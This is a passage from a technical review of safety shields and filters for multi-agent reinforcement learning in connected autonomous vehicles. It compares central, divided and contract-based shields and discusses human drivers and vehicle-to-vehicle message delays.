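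Either way, someone has to compute the table, and its size grows exponentially with the number of cars. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) models a platoon whose cars have speeds between −10 and 20 m/s and must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres apart. The right-hand column below shows the number of states of such a platoon, with speeds in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres. The middle column is based on the five manoeuvres of the on-ramp example.

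| Cars | Joint actions | Platoon states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50,944 |
| 3 | 125 | about 162 million |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | about 5 × 10³² |

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, the front one of which could not be controlled. They stopped the program after 12 hours, when it had done less than 3% of the work. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed central shields for two agents on four small grid maps. Those agents had no collisions, and on three of the maps they also reached their targets in fewer steps than agents without a shield. The synthesis failed with more than two agents.

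### Dividing the road

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues responded by dividing the map among several shields. In their grid tests, each factored shield covers a block of 3 × 3 cells and any agents inside it. To cross into the next block, an agent sends one request to leave its current block and another to join the next. It crosses only if both shields approve. Otherwise it stays where it is, which the current block's shield has already allowed for.

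The guarantee is as strong as the central shield's if the abstract model is right. On the grid maps, two agents again had no collisions and took slightly more steps than under central shields, for example 14.0 instead of 12.0 on one map. Four agents on a flat plane, with positions rounded to 0.1 units, had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, they had about 207 collisions in one layout and 14,419 in the other.

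The method relies on "stay" as a safe default, but a moving car cannot stay where it is. At 25 m/s, with brakes that deliver 6 m/s², a car needs 52 metres to stop, so it would have to be told of a refusal at least 52 metres before the border. Blocks on a motorway would therefore have to be long and would contain more cars. Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields save little work unless very few agents interact. At the on-ramp, cars A, B and C and the human driver H would all be in the same block.

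Fixed borders also cause needless stops. If two cars drive one behind the other across a border, the first block's shield has no information that the car in front will get out of the way, so it holds back the car behind. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removes the borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k time steps. As the agents move, software groups them by position and computes a merged shield on the spot for those close together. The shield splits again when they separate.

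Xiao and colleagues tested these dynamic shields in a simple simulation of particles with momentum and a brake. With the shields, groups of 4, 8 and 12 agents had no collisions in ten test runs per setting. Groups of 12 with only a collision penalty averaged between 27 and 44 collisions. A CBF filter also prevented every collision, and its agents earned slightly more reward than the shielded agents in groups of 4 and slightly less in groups of 12.

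However, when all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central shield. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this but do not analyse how the computing time grows. Twelve agents with six actions each have about 2.2 billion joint actions. This worst case would occur on a full on-ramp, when the cars most need protection.

The limited look-ahead also weakens the guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues point out that checking k steps ahead does not establish safety beyond those steps, so a shield that looks ahead for less time than a car needs to stop has the same defect as a one-step filter.

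Xiao and colleagues also tested a version that learns the model of the environment instead of getting it from a designer. With eight agents, its safety rate over time steps stayed above 90%, which still allows many collisions. They removed the brake action for this test, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from errors in the learned model.

### Dividing the table

A designer can instead keep the central table and split its entries into one list per agent. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) did this for agents that cannot communicate. According to Adalat and colleagues, the software starts each state with one joint action known to be safe, then tries to add more actions to the agents' lists. It keeps an addition only if every resulting combination is safe and each agent can still work out which state the shield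 is in.

At the crossing, the software could start from both cars waiting. It can add "go" to car 1's list, but it can't then add "go" to car 2's list, because that would allow both cars to go. The order in which the software tries the cars therefore decides which one has right of way.

In a poster on the method, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including one where agents have momentum, compared with thousands during training without a shield. In several tasks, the agents also performed about as well as agents under central shields, so losing the safe behaviour that the split forbids did not always hurt performance much. The method reduces radio messages, but it still requires computing the central table first, so the growth problem remains.

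It also needs all agents to observe the same information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) note in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that earlier multi-agent shields worked only under this condition, and that most real tasks do not meet it. Cars A and C at the on-ramp do not meet it either, because each sees its own five nearest neighbours.

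*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each agent's shield a memory to deal with this. The designer describes which states should follow which, and software compiles the description into a global shield and then into local ones. A local shield tracks every global situation that fits what its agent has observed so far and permits only the actions allowed in all of them, which sometimes leaves no action available. For example, if A cannot tell whether C is 10 or 40 metres behind, A may do only what is safe at both distances.

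Yang and Yoshida ran tests on small grids with two or three agents that chose at random among their permitted actions. No agents collided under a shield. The table shows their results for three agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. "No action left" means that a shield could not certify any action for its agent.

| Shield | Sight | Collision | No action left | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
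| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Strict | 1 cell | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 0 | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0 | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The percentages do not carry over to roads, because three agents in seven free cells are more cramped than any traffic and random driving is a harsh test. The effect of limited sight probably does carry over. A car has fewer permitted actions when it cannot see where the other cars are, and V2V messages can restore those actions by narrowing down where the others may be. The strict shield avoids running out of permitted actions by keeping the agents in place most of the time.

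### Promises in a line

Brorholt and colleagues do not build the central table. In their platoon of ten cars, each of the nine followers observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two. Once a second, each follower brakes, coasts or accelerates, changing its speed by at most 2 m/s.

The joint safety rule cannot be divided by giving each follower a shield that keeps the gap ahead of it safe, because no such shield exists for any follower except the last. A car cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and in this model a collision stops both cars, so the car that was hit can no longer control the gap ahead of it.

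Assume-guarantee reasoning removes the obstacle. Each car's shield can assume that the car behind will never hit it, because that car's shield guarantees this. The last car's shield needs no such assumption because no car is behind it, so the proof starts there and moves forward one car at a time. Human drivers do much the same when they watch the car ahead and trust the driver behind to do likewise.

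All nine followers have the same task, so they can share one table, which the software computed in 6.5 seconds. To compare a central shield directly with a divided one, Brorholt and colleagues shrank the three-car problem by capping the gaps at 50 metres. The central shield then took 78 minutes to compute, and the divided one took 3 seconds. The cars don't need to exchange messages on the road because their designer decided beforehand what each car must guarantee.

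A divided shield permits fewer actions than a central one could, and the platoon results suggest that this leads to larger gaps between vehicles. Brorholt and colleagues score policies by the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. Their best shielded policy works out to an average gap of about 29 metres. The best policy that MAPPO learned without a shield averaged about 19 metres, but it drove close enough to create some risk of a crash. The two policies also came from different learning methods, so the shield does not explain the whole difference.

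The designer has to find suitable promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. The promises must also be ordered so that each car relies only on cars earlier in the order. Platoons and queues at traffic lights have such an order.

### Promises in a circle

On a busy single-lane roundabout, every car has another car behind it. No car can be proved safe without assumptions about another car, so a car-by-car proof has no starting point. Two cars are enough to create this circular dependency. At the on-ramp, A can merge safely if C guarantees to keep the gap open, but C can safely guarantee that only if A guarantees not to brake hard once it is in the lane.

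Circular reasoning can go wrong because each car's guarantee depends on the other's. If each car is guaranteed to keep its distance only as long as the other does, both guarantees can fail at the same moment, with neither failing first. Brorholt and colleagues therefore rule out circular reasoning.

Adalat and colleagues check all the agents' obligations together. Their contract gives each agent one obligation, and together the obligations imply the group's safety rule. At the crossing, a contract could oblige car 2 to wait, so that car 1's shield can permit "go". The software combines the obligations with the model of the environment and removes states round by round, as in an ordinary safety game. A state remains only if the software can give every agent a list of actions such that every combination of listed actions meets all the obligations and leads to another remaining state.

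If the starting state remains, the contract is certified. The circular dependence among the promises is then harmless, because the promises hold at the start and every permitted combination of actions preserves them for one more step. Each agent receives its own list and needs no messages during the drive, as long as it can tell from its own observations which list applies.

One of their test environments resembles C's situation at the on-ramp. Two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates, and a third, the runner, has to pass through and must always have a way back. Without promises, the runner's shield must allow for a holder walking away, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. Once the holders commit to staying until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can go through. In three of the six environments, including this one, independent permissions could not enforce the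 chosen safety rule. In the other three, agents earned higher rewards with contracts than with ordinary separate shields.

The software also searches for the contracts, so the designer has less to work out by hand. For a car platoon, it checked 12,001 combinations of obligations and certified 22. During training, a selection rule tries the certified contracts and increasingly favours those under which the team earns the most reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so a poor choice lowers the reward without compromising safety.

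But the check runs over the joint state of all agents, multiplied by the states of all their obligations, which brings back the growth that Brorholt and colleagues had avoided. The standard versions of the six environments have only two or three learning agents. The platoon has two followers, speeds from 0 to 2 instead of −10 to 20, and gaps of up to 20 instead of 200. None of the environments is a road crossing or a roundabout. Ten cars on a roundabout lack the order that the fast method requires, and the method that can handle a circle requires a table far too large to compute.

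Xu and colleagues' filter avoids the table by fixing one promise in advance, to brake along the announced route, and checking it only for the cars' current state. That was enough on their simulated roundabout, but the filter rejects any action that fails the braking check, even when a more complex promise, such as C holding a gap open until A has merged, would justify it.

### From cells to roads

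Most of the results above come from grids where an agent moves one cell at a time and can stop immediately. Real vehicles have continuous speeds and positions, which a table-based shield must divide into intervals. The shield treats all states within the same intervals alike, so to remain safe it must permit only actions that are safe in all of them.

Suppose a shield rounds speeds up to the next multiple of 2 m/s and gaps down to the next multiple of 5 metres. It then treats a car at 18.1 m/s as if it were driving at 20 m/s. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², this raises its assumed stopping distance from 27 to 33 metres, and rounding the gap down can add nearly 5 metres more. The car therefore leaves up to 11 metres more road free than braking requires, which is room for two more cars in dense traffic.

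Finer steps reduce the waste but enlarge the table. Halving every step doubles the number of values of each variable. This makes the table 8 times as large for one platoon follower, whose state has three variables, and 32 times as large for three cars in a central shield. For ten cars in Xu and colleagues' model, which have fifty variables in total, the factor is 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. This makes it more important to split the rule among the cars, because a local table has few variables to refine.

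All of these methods also need a discrete model and a safety rule in advance. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) proposes learning the shield when neither is available, but only for cooperative agents that observe everything. In traffic with human drivers, the agents are not all cooperative and cannot observe everything.

In Brorholt and colleagues' platoon, the only car the system doesn't control drives at the front, where the followers' shields can account for anything it might do. A human driver at the back would be a bigger problem, because the chain of guarantees starts with the last car and a human driver has no shield to guarantee that they won't hit the car ahead.

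## What each vehicle assumes about the others' next move

A human driver breaks a platoon's chain of guarantees because no filter controls what that driver does next. Two CAVs have a milder version of the same problem at every time step. Suppose car C follows car A. After a time step of length Δt, the gap between them is

gap(next) = gap(now) + (v_A − v_C) · Δt

where v_A and v_C are the two cars' speeds during the step. C's filter chooses v_C, but A's filter chooses v_A. To check whether the gap will stay large enough, C needs a value for v_A before A has driven the step.

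C can assume that A will slow down as much as its brakes allow. It can also wait for A to announce its speed, or the two can agree in advance how much each may shrink the gap. If a human is driving A, C can only predict what A will do. Researchers have built safety methods on each of these assumptions. The choice affects how many cars get through and whose behaviour the safety guarantee covers.

### Expecting the worst

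In their 2025 Hybrid Safety Shield, Hegde and Bouroche make the most cautious assumption. C's filter uses the speed A would have after one step of the worst possible acceleration, which for a car in front means full braking. If C's safety condition holds at that speed, it also holds if A brakes gently or not at all. Each car needs only its neighbours' positions and speeds and doesn't have to wait for their decisions.

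This caution requires little extra distance while the cars are only following each other. The filter runs fifteen times a second, so if A can brake at 6 m/s², A loses at most 0.4 m/s in one step, which shortens the gap by less than 3 centimetres. With the shield's decay rate of 0.0325, C may hold its speed as long as the gap is at least about 0.8 metres longer than required.

Merging is harder. The shield requires a half-second gap both ahead of and behind the merging car. At 25 m/s, that is 12.5 metres on each side, so a 5-metre car needs an opening of about 30 metres. Cars that follow each other at the minimum gap leave only 12.5 metres between them. If A is on the ramp and C is on the motorway, the shield does not require C to make room, because C's filter reacts only to the car ahead in its own lane. C's policy therefore has to learn to slow down for A.

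Hegde and Bouroche first tested the shield in light traffic (two to six cars) and moderate traffic (four to eight) on a motorway with a 100-metre merging section. Over 100 test episodes, the shielded cars had no crashes, while unshielded ones averaged 6.3 in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic. With the shield, average speed rose slightly in light traffic, from 27.7 to 28.4 m/s, and fell slightly in moderate traffic, from 27.3 to 26.5 m/s. The shielded cars also learned faster, reaching their best policy after 13,200 training episodes in light traffic and 16,200 in moderate traffic, compared with 19,800 and 18,400 for unshielded cars.

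An earlier study of this shield left out denser traffic because it might not offer enough chances for a safe lane change. When Hegde and Bouroche later trained policies with the same shield and 7 to 11 cars, the policies did not converge. Average speed was 22.0 m/s, compared with 26.3 m/s without a shield, and only 53% of the cars on the ramp reached the motorway.

They attribute the failure to a lack of safe openings. This disrupts learning, probably because the shield overrules most attempts to merge. "Turn left" then usually has the same result as "cruise", and the penalty for lingering on the ramp grows either way, so the policy gets little information about which choice was better. Whether an opening appears also depends on other cars that are still learning.

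### Waiting for an announcement

In February 2026, Hegde and Bouroche replaced part of the worst-case assumption with speeds shared between cars. In their Multi-Agent Safety Shield, a car works out its own safe speed and sends it to the cars that depend on it, which use that speed in their own safety conditions.

The announcements have to come in a workable order. The shield's predecessor, Hegde and Bouroche's 2024 design, simply let the cars decide one after another from front to back. The new shield draws up a dependency graph, which lists for each car the cars whose decisions it needs first:

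- A car that stays in its lane depends on the car ahead of it.
- If another car is moving into the space between them, the following car depends on that car instead.
- A car that changes lanes depends on the car ahead in its old lane and the car ahead in its new lane.

Suppose all cars at the on-ramp are CAVs and A starts to merge between B, in front, and C, behind. B chooses its speed first and announces it. A uses that speed to choose its own, and C then uses A's. As soon as A starts to move over, C treats A as the car ahead and drops back, before A is fully in the lane. The earlier shield did not make C yield like this.

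A, the merging car, makes the worst-case assumption about C, the rear car in the target lane, and may start to merge only if the gap to C is safe under that assumption. If A waited for an announcement from C instead, each car would be waiting for the other's decision and neither could calculate a speed. Hegde and Bouroche avoid this deadlock by leaving C out of A's dependencies. The new shield therefore still relies on the old worst-case assumption when A starts to merge, which is the most delicate part of the manoeuvre.

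On a straight road, every car depends only on cars further ahead, so the graph cannot contain a loop. On a full roundabout, each car follows another all the way round, so the same rules would leave every car waiting for the one ahead. Hegde and Bouroche have not yet tried the shield at junctions. The cars also have to decide one after another, so if ten in a row must finish within one fifteenth of a second, each has less than 7 milliseconds to receive a message, calculate and reply.

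#### A reward for driving closer

Hegde and Bouroche also changed the reward. Since the shield prevents collisions, they dropped the collision penalty and reversed the headway term. The standard version from Chen and colleagues rewards a longer gap. The customised version is

r_h = −log(d / (0.5 · v))

where d is the distance to the car ahead and v is the car's speed. At 25 m/s, this term is 0 for a gap of 12.5 metres and −0.69 for a gap of 25 metres, so cars gain by closing up to the limit that the shield enforces. A car could also shorten its gap by driving slowly, so the speed term has four times the weight of the headway term. The merging term has eight times the weight.

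They trained each version five times, for 20,000 episodes each, and tested the best policies in 100 new episodes of dense traffic:

| Controller | Reward | Shortest time gap | Average speed | Ramp cars that merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | standard | 0 s | 26.3 m/s | 77% |
| Chen and colleagues' supervisor | standard | 0 s | 25.8 m/s | 89% |
| Hybrid Safety Shield | standard | 0.72 s | 22.0 m/s | 53% |
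| Hybrid Safety Shield | customised | 0.64 s | 23.9 m/s | 70% |
| Multi-Agent Safety Shield | standard | 0.59 s | 23.2 m/s | 69% |
| Multi-Agent Safety Shield | customised | 0.59 s | 24.7 m/s | 83% |

Both shields kept every gap above the required half second. With the customised reward, the new shield got 83% of the ramp cars onto the motorway, and its cars drove only 6% slower than unshielded ones.

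The new reward and the new shield contribute about equally to the improvement. With the old shield, the new reward raised the merging rate by 17 percentage points, and switching to the new shield added another 13. Hegde and Bouroche describe the first increase as small and the second as significant, although the first is larger.

The customised reward also made training more stable. With the standard reward, the new shield's policies did well early but then settled on worse behaviour, and results varied widely between runs. With the customised reward, performance rose steadily in all five runs.

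Knowing the next speed of the car ahead probably accounts for only a small part of the gain. With the customised reward, the shortest time gap fell from 0.64 to 0.59 seconds. At these speeds the reduction is a little over a metre, close to the extra 0.8 metres that the worst-case assumption requires in the calculation above. The rule that C must yield once A has started to merge probably matters more, and Hegde and Bouroche also credit the gaps that cars create by slowing down.

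In the table, the new shield's merging rate is 6 percentage points higher than that of the unshielded policies, but this difference could be due to chance because the unshielded rate has a standard error of 15 points.

### Sharing out the distance

Xu and colleagues' filter lets each car act without assuming the worst about the others or waiting for them to choose. The filter checks whether all cars could still brake to a standstill, and it allows the smallest gap during that stop to shrink by up to a set fraction per time step. Two cars can divide this allowance between them before either chooses an action, and each then keeps to its own share regardless of what the other does.

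Suppose the smallest gap during the planned stop is 4 metres more than the required clearance, and the filter allows that margin to shrink by half. The two cars then have 2 metres to divide. Equal shares waste space. If C is behind A, C can use its share by braking later, but A can hardly use its own because the planned stop already has it braking as hard as possible.

Xu and colleagues therefore give a larger share to the car that has the other in front of it. Car i's share is

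ρᵢ = (fᵢ + 4.6) / (fᵢ + fⱼ + 9.2)

where fᵢ is how many metres car j is ahead of car i, or zero if it is not ahead, and 4.6 metres is the length of a car. If C is 20 metres behind A, C's share is 24.6 / 29.2, or 84%, and A's is 16%. Two cars side by side get half each. The shares always add up to one. The safety proof works for any such division, so the formula affects only how freely each car can move.

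#### How two correct checks can miss a collision

A car also needs to measure how much of its share it is using. In an earlier method, which Xu and colleagues included in their comparison, each car compares its planned position with the other car's backup position, which is where the other car would be at that moment if it had started to brake along its route. The check can fail because the other car may not be there.

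We can treat the cars as points on a map marked in metres. If both brake, car 1 will be at (0, 0) and car 2 at (3, 0), 3 metres apart. Instead, both drive 2 metres further and steer slightly towards each other. Car 1 ends up at (0.764, 2) and car 2 at (2.236, 2).

Car 1 checks its new position against car 2's backup position:

√((3 − 0.764)² + 2²) = 3.00 metres

Car 2 gets the same result when it checks against (0, 0). Neither car appears to have lost any distance, so both checks would pass even if the rule allowed no loss. But the actual gap is 2.236 − 0.764 = 1.47 metres, less than half of what each car calculated.

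Each car's forward movement took it away from the other's backup position, which offset its sideways movement towards that position. In reality, both cars moved forward together, so this did not separate them. The equal split is exact in continuous time, where the two cars' effects on the distance add up, but over a whole time step the effects interact and their sum can be wrong.

#### Measuring along the same line

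Xu and colleagues solve this by having both cars measure in the same direction. Each car receives the other's state and route, calculates both backup positions and finds the direction that separates them. Because both use the same data, they find the same direction. In the example, it runs along the first coordinate, from car 1 to car 2. Each car may move towards the other along this line only as far as its share allows.

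If the gap between the cars is allowed to shrink by 1 metre and they split this equally, each may move 0.5 metres towards the other. The filters then reject both planned movements of 0.764 metres as too large. If each car keeps to its 0.5 metres, the gap along the line is still at least 2 metres. The distance between two points is never shorter than their distance along one direction, so the cars are at least 2 metres apart, however far forward they drive.

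Real cars are rectangles that can turn, so the filter applies the limit to each car's corners. It repeats the check for every time step until both cars would have stopped, using a separate separating direction for each step. Each car broadcasts its state and route once per step, without having to announce its action. The trade-off is that the filter forbids some safe combinations of actions. If car 1 wants to move 0.8 metres towards car 2 while car 2 stays where it is, 2.2 metres remain, but the filter forbids the move because it exceeds car 1's share.

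Xu and colleagues also ran their own filter with the earlier check and an equal split when they compared filters on the simulated roundabout and intersection. In 4 of 60 runs, the cars left the certified set of states from which all of them can brake safely. The older backup filter had 14 such runs, but it also looks a fixed distance ahead, so the split may not account for all of them. The equal split led to no collisions, and slightly more cars per second reached their exits with it. Although the flaw did little visible harm in an hour of simulated traffic, it removes the guarantee.

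### One computer or many

A central computer that chooses all the cars' actions together doesn't need to divide the metre between them. It could let car 1 use all of it whenever car 2 needs none. Xu and colleagues built a centralised version of their filter to find out how much worse the filter performs when the metre is divided.

The central version also had no collisions, and traffic flowed just as well, with 1.21 cars per second reaching their exits compared with 1.20 in the divided version. But it switched cars to full braking more than twice as often, 7.4 times per 1,000 car-steps instead of 3.3. When the central program's solution fails the final check for a pair of cars, the program brakes both, whereas in the divided version each car can brake only itself.

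Computing time matters more, because the central program has to solve one problem for all the cars, and the time it needs grows faster than the number of cars. With 20 or more cars, it took longer than the 100 milliseconds available per step. With the divided filter, the average time rose only from 3.3 milliseconds for 2 cars to 8.0 for 50, assuming every car has its own processor.

The divided filter scales this well because each car's filter has to account for only the cars it could reach before both have stopped. Cars drive more slowly in dense traffic, so their reach is shorter. Even with 30 to 50 cars on the roundabout, the car with the most neighbours had only 9 to 12. In the densest traffic, cars drove up to 5% slower with the divided filter than under the central program.

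### A driver who announces nothing

Announcements and agreed shares do not work for the human driver H at the on-ramp, who broadcasts no speed and has agreed to no share. Giving H a share of zero and making A responsible for the whole loss would not help either. In Xu and colleagues' method, a car with a share of zero may come no closer than its backup position. If H is approaching A from behind, zero is the most demanding share, because H would have to brake fully at once.

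Chen and colleagues' priority-based supervisor relies on prediction instead. Hegde and Bouroche point out that the supervisor needs a central server to monitor and communicate with the cars, which limits how far it can scale.

In Chen and colleagues' dense-traffic test, the supervisor got 89% of the ramp cars onto the motorway, more than any other controller. But it also let cars collide, even though every vehicle was a CAV. The results do not include the number of crashes, so it is unclear how often the supervisor failed. Human drivers are harder to predict than CAVs, but the simulated ones follow fixed formulas.

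#### Drivers who break the rules

*Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Challenging Scenarios* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) tests CAVs in simulated traffic with ordinary unconnected vehicles and one hazard vehicle, which either runs a red light at an intersection or brakes suddenly on a motorway. The CAVs share what their cameras and laser scanners detect within 100 metres, and roadside sensors add their own data, so a CAV can learn about a hazard that it cannot see itself.

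The safety shield makes different assumptions about different vehicles. For a vehicle ahead, connected or not, it requires a gap that allows for a reaction delay and for hard braking by both vehicles. If A drives at 20 m/s behind a car at 15 m/s and both can brake at 6 m/s², the braking part is

20² / (2 · 6) − 15² / (2 · 6) ≈ 15 metres

The shield adds a distance to account for the delay, plus a fixed buffer. For other CAVs, Zhang and colleagues also use the recent actions those cars report, so that two CAVs do not merge into the same space from opposite sides.

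The shield tests every available manoeuvre in this way and lets the policy choose only among those that pass. If none passes, the car makes an emergency stop, which may come too late. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the check covers vehicles ahead and behind in the car's own lane and the lanes beside it. It is designed for cases such as a car ahead braking hard. A car that runs a red light and crosses from the side is not in any of these positions, so avoiding it seems to depend mainly on the learned policy and the shared sensor data. Zhang and colleagues report a significantly higher rate of collision-free runs, but they do not prove that collisions cannot happen.

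#### Correcting a wrong prediction

A car can also correct its prediction as it drives. *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Deshpande and Jankovic, 2025) describes a merging controller that does this without a learned policy. Each car calculates the best speeds for itself and all nearby cars, but applies only its own. It then compares what the others did with what it had calculated for them.

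Suppose A calculates that C will slow to 18 m/s, but C stays at 20 m/s. A's program treats the 2 m/s difference as a known disturbance and adds it to its forecast for C. The correction builds up over a few tenths of a second, and A then plans for C to drive faster than the calculation alone would suggest. A needs only C's position and speed, which C can broadcast in a standard safety message ten times a second or A can measure with its own sensors.

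To test the method, Deshpande and Jankovic did 100 runs with 20 cars in which one car in the middle of the traffic lost power and rolled to a stop. They counted a run as a collision if the safety circles around two vehicles overlapped. A central version of the controller, which assumes that every car follows the plan, led to collisions in all 100 runs, compared with 7 for the correcting version. In some of the central version's runs, cars ahead of the broken one had assumed it would speed up.

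That is a large improvement, but there were still 7 collisions in 100 runs, which shows that correction has limits: a car can correct an error only after it has occurred. A car rolling to a stop is also one of the mildest surprises in traffic. Deshpande and Jankovic consider the test a step towards driving alongside humans, but they did not simulate human drivers. Their cars also move along fixed paths, so none can swerve.

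The same work deals with a different kind of deadlock from the one in the dependency graph. If two cars approach the merge point at the same distance and speed, each may keep slowing down for the other until both stop. A common remedy is to let cars through in order of arrival, but this can force a fast, heavy vehicle to brake for a slow, light one.

Deshpande and Jankovic's controller does not set which car goes first. For two cars under the centralized version, they show mathematically that the equilibrium in which both cars yield to each other is unstable. With their settings, a small difference between the cars grows more than fivefold every second, so one soon pulls ahead. In a test with four cars in almost perfectly matched positions, no car slowed below 5 m/s.

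In 500 runs with 20 cars, the controller caused no collisions. Compared with a first-come, first-served rule, it reduced the energy lost in braking by 47% and raised the average speed by about 5.5%. It did worse than the rule in a few runs with very evenly matched cars.

### What a guarantee would have to assume about people

The methods with the strongest guarantees exclude human drivers. Hegde and Bouroche designed both shields for traffic made up entirely of CAVs. The Hybrid Safety Shield's worst-case assumption covers only how hard a car in front might brake or how fast one behind might accelerate, so it doesn't fully account for human drivers. The shield relies on the other cars' shields to stop them from cutting in, and H has no such shield.

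Xu and colleagues also assume that every vehicle is a CAV, and the small gaps their filter allows depend on this assumption. When filtered cars drove routes recorded from human drivers at a real roundabout, they had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car that was 1.4 seconds away. For the human drivers, the chance was 50% at 3.9 seconds. In one case, the circulating car had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let the other in. The filter allowed this because it has no right-of-way rule and the circulating car was certain to cooperate. A human driver with right of way might not expect to brake.

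Allowing for human drivers requires larger gaps between cars. Suppose A merges at 20 m/s in front of a car travelling at 25 m/s, and both can brake at 6 m/s². If the car behind is C and starts to brake at the same moment as A, a gap of 19 metres is enough. If it is H, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap has to be 56 metres. Hegde and Bouroche (2024) propose larger distances of this kind for mixed traffic as future work.

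Even a 56-metre gap is enough only if H brakes. If H might be asleep, no gap is long enough, because A may have to stop for something ahead and H would eventually hit A from behind. A filter that allowed for anything a person might do would never let A drive in front of a human driver. Any guarantee for mixed traffic therefore has to include a minimum standard of human competence, such as a maximum reaction time, and it holds only for drivers who meet that standard.

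Pedestrians and cyclists are even further from being covered by these guarantees. Xu and colleagues used only the parts of the roundabout recordings with no road users except cars and vans, and they leave other road users to later work. The motorway tests include no pedestrians or cyclists either. A pedestrian has no lane or announced route for a filter to check, and can step into the road within a car's stopping distance. To be sure of stopping for someone who might step out 10 metres ahead, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² could drive no faster than about 39 km/h, even if it reacted instantly.

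## Late, lost and false messages between vehicles

Even on a road without human drivers, the guarantees would depend on the radio link between the cars. Xu and colleagues' proof depends on their assumption that messages arrive reliably and without delay, because two cars can limit their movements separately only if both calculate the limits from the same current data.

Xu and colleagues did not test late or missing messages, so what follows is an inference from the proof. If one car has older data than the other, the two cars calculate different limits. The gap between them can then become too small even if each car keeps to its own limit.

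### Working with an old message

Suppose car C follows car A, both at 13.9 m/s, and A starts to brake at 6 m/s² just after sending C a message. That message is now 0.2 seconds old and is the latest C has, so C has to estimate where A is. The simplest way is to assume that A has kept its speed, which makes the estimate wrong by ½ · 6 · 0.2² = 0.12 metres.

The error is much larger by the time both cars stop. C's filter calculates A's 16-metre stop as if A were starting to brake now, but A started 0.2 seconds ago, which is 0.2 · 13.9 ≈ 2.8 metres further back. The filter therefore places A's stopping point 2.8 metres too far ahead, which is far more than the 0.10-metre clearance in Xu and colleagues' filter.

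A single old message does not necessarily cause a crash. With λ = 0.5, the filter lets C hold 13.9 m/s only if it is nearly 4 metres behind A, because C's share of the allowed loss must cover the 1.39 metres it travels in a time step. If C receives current data after 0.2 seconds, about a metre is left and it can still stop in time. But if every message is 0.2 seconds old, C starts to slow down too late and keeps overestimating the room ahead. In a step-by-step calculation of this case, C hits A at 2 to 3 m/s while both are braking.

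For cars side by side, old data can also change the direction in which they measure. In the earlier map example, two cars that brake now will stop at (0, 0) and (3, 0), and the second coordinate points forward along the road. Suppose they must stay at least 2 metres apart and share the spare metre equally. Each may then move 0.5 metres towards the other. Now suppose car 2 has already begun to brake and car 1 has missed the message. Car 1's old data put car 2's stopping place 2.8 metres too far forward, at (3, 2.8), so car 1 calculates a gap of

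√(3² + 2.8²) = 4.10 metres

and takes half of the spare 2.10 metres, or 1.05. It also measures along the slanting line towards (3, 2.8), where moving 1.44 metres sideways counts as only 1.05 metres. If car 1 moves that far and car 2 moves its 0.5 metres, they end up 1.06 metres apart instead of 2, although neither has exceeded its own limit.

A car that notices a missing message can protect itself by braking. Braking along the announced route uses none of the car's share, so the gap stays large enough even if the other car uses its whole share. The drawback is frequent braking. If 1% of messages went missing at random, a car with ten neighbours would miss at least one message in almost 10% of time steps. That would mean about 96 switches to full braking per 1,000 steps, compared with 3.3 in Xu and colleagues' test with perfect communication. Even if only 0.1% of messages were lost, there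 would be about 10 switches per 1,000 steps.

Delays shorter than a time step are easier to handle. Once a car has chosen its action, it can calculate its next state and broadcast it in advance. The message then has most of the 0.1-second step to arrive. This works only as well as the car can predict its own movement.

### How old the data get

The age of a car's data depends on how long messages take to arrive and how long ago the last one came. Deshpande and Jankovic's merging controller uses the basic safety message, which cars broadcast ten times a second under the SAE J2735 standard. It contains the car's position, speed, acceleration, heading, steering angle and size. Even if messages arrived instantly, the data would be 0.1 seconds old just before the next one arrived. Xu and colleagues' filter also needs each car's planned route, which Deshpande and Jankovic do not list among the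 message's contents.

Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured delays of 10 to 20 milliseconds between tenth-scale model cars that exchanged messages by Wi-Fi. But the cars sent a message only every 200 milliseconds, so the data could be 220 milliseconds old. The researchers expect delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds in production networks because of congestion, handovers between transmitters and security processing, but they give no source for that range.

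Delays also vary from message to message, and engineers call this variation jitter. Paul, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Jitter Performance Evaluation for Resilient Vehicular Systems*, cite field tests with IEEE 802.11p, a form of Wi-Fi for vehicles, in which jitter exceeded 100 milliseconds when the two cars were far apart. Interference from other vehicles' transmissions also increases jitter. At the on-ramp, A and C are close together, so distance matters less, but in dense traffic, where cars have the least room, many of them compete for the same radio channel.

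Paul and colleagues also cite a deadline of 40 milliseconds for emergency braking messages. A car that broadcasts every 100 milliseconds can meet it only by sending an extra message as soon as it brakes. In their numerical model, adapting transmission power and other radio resources to conditions cut average exposure to risk to about a third of its level under a fixed allocation.

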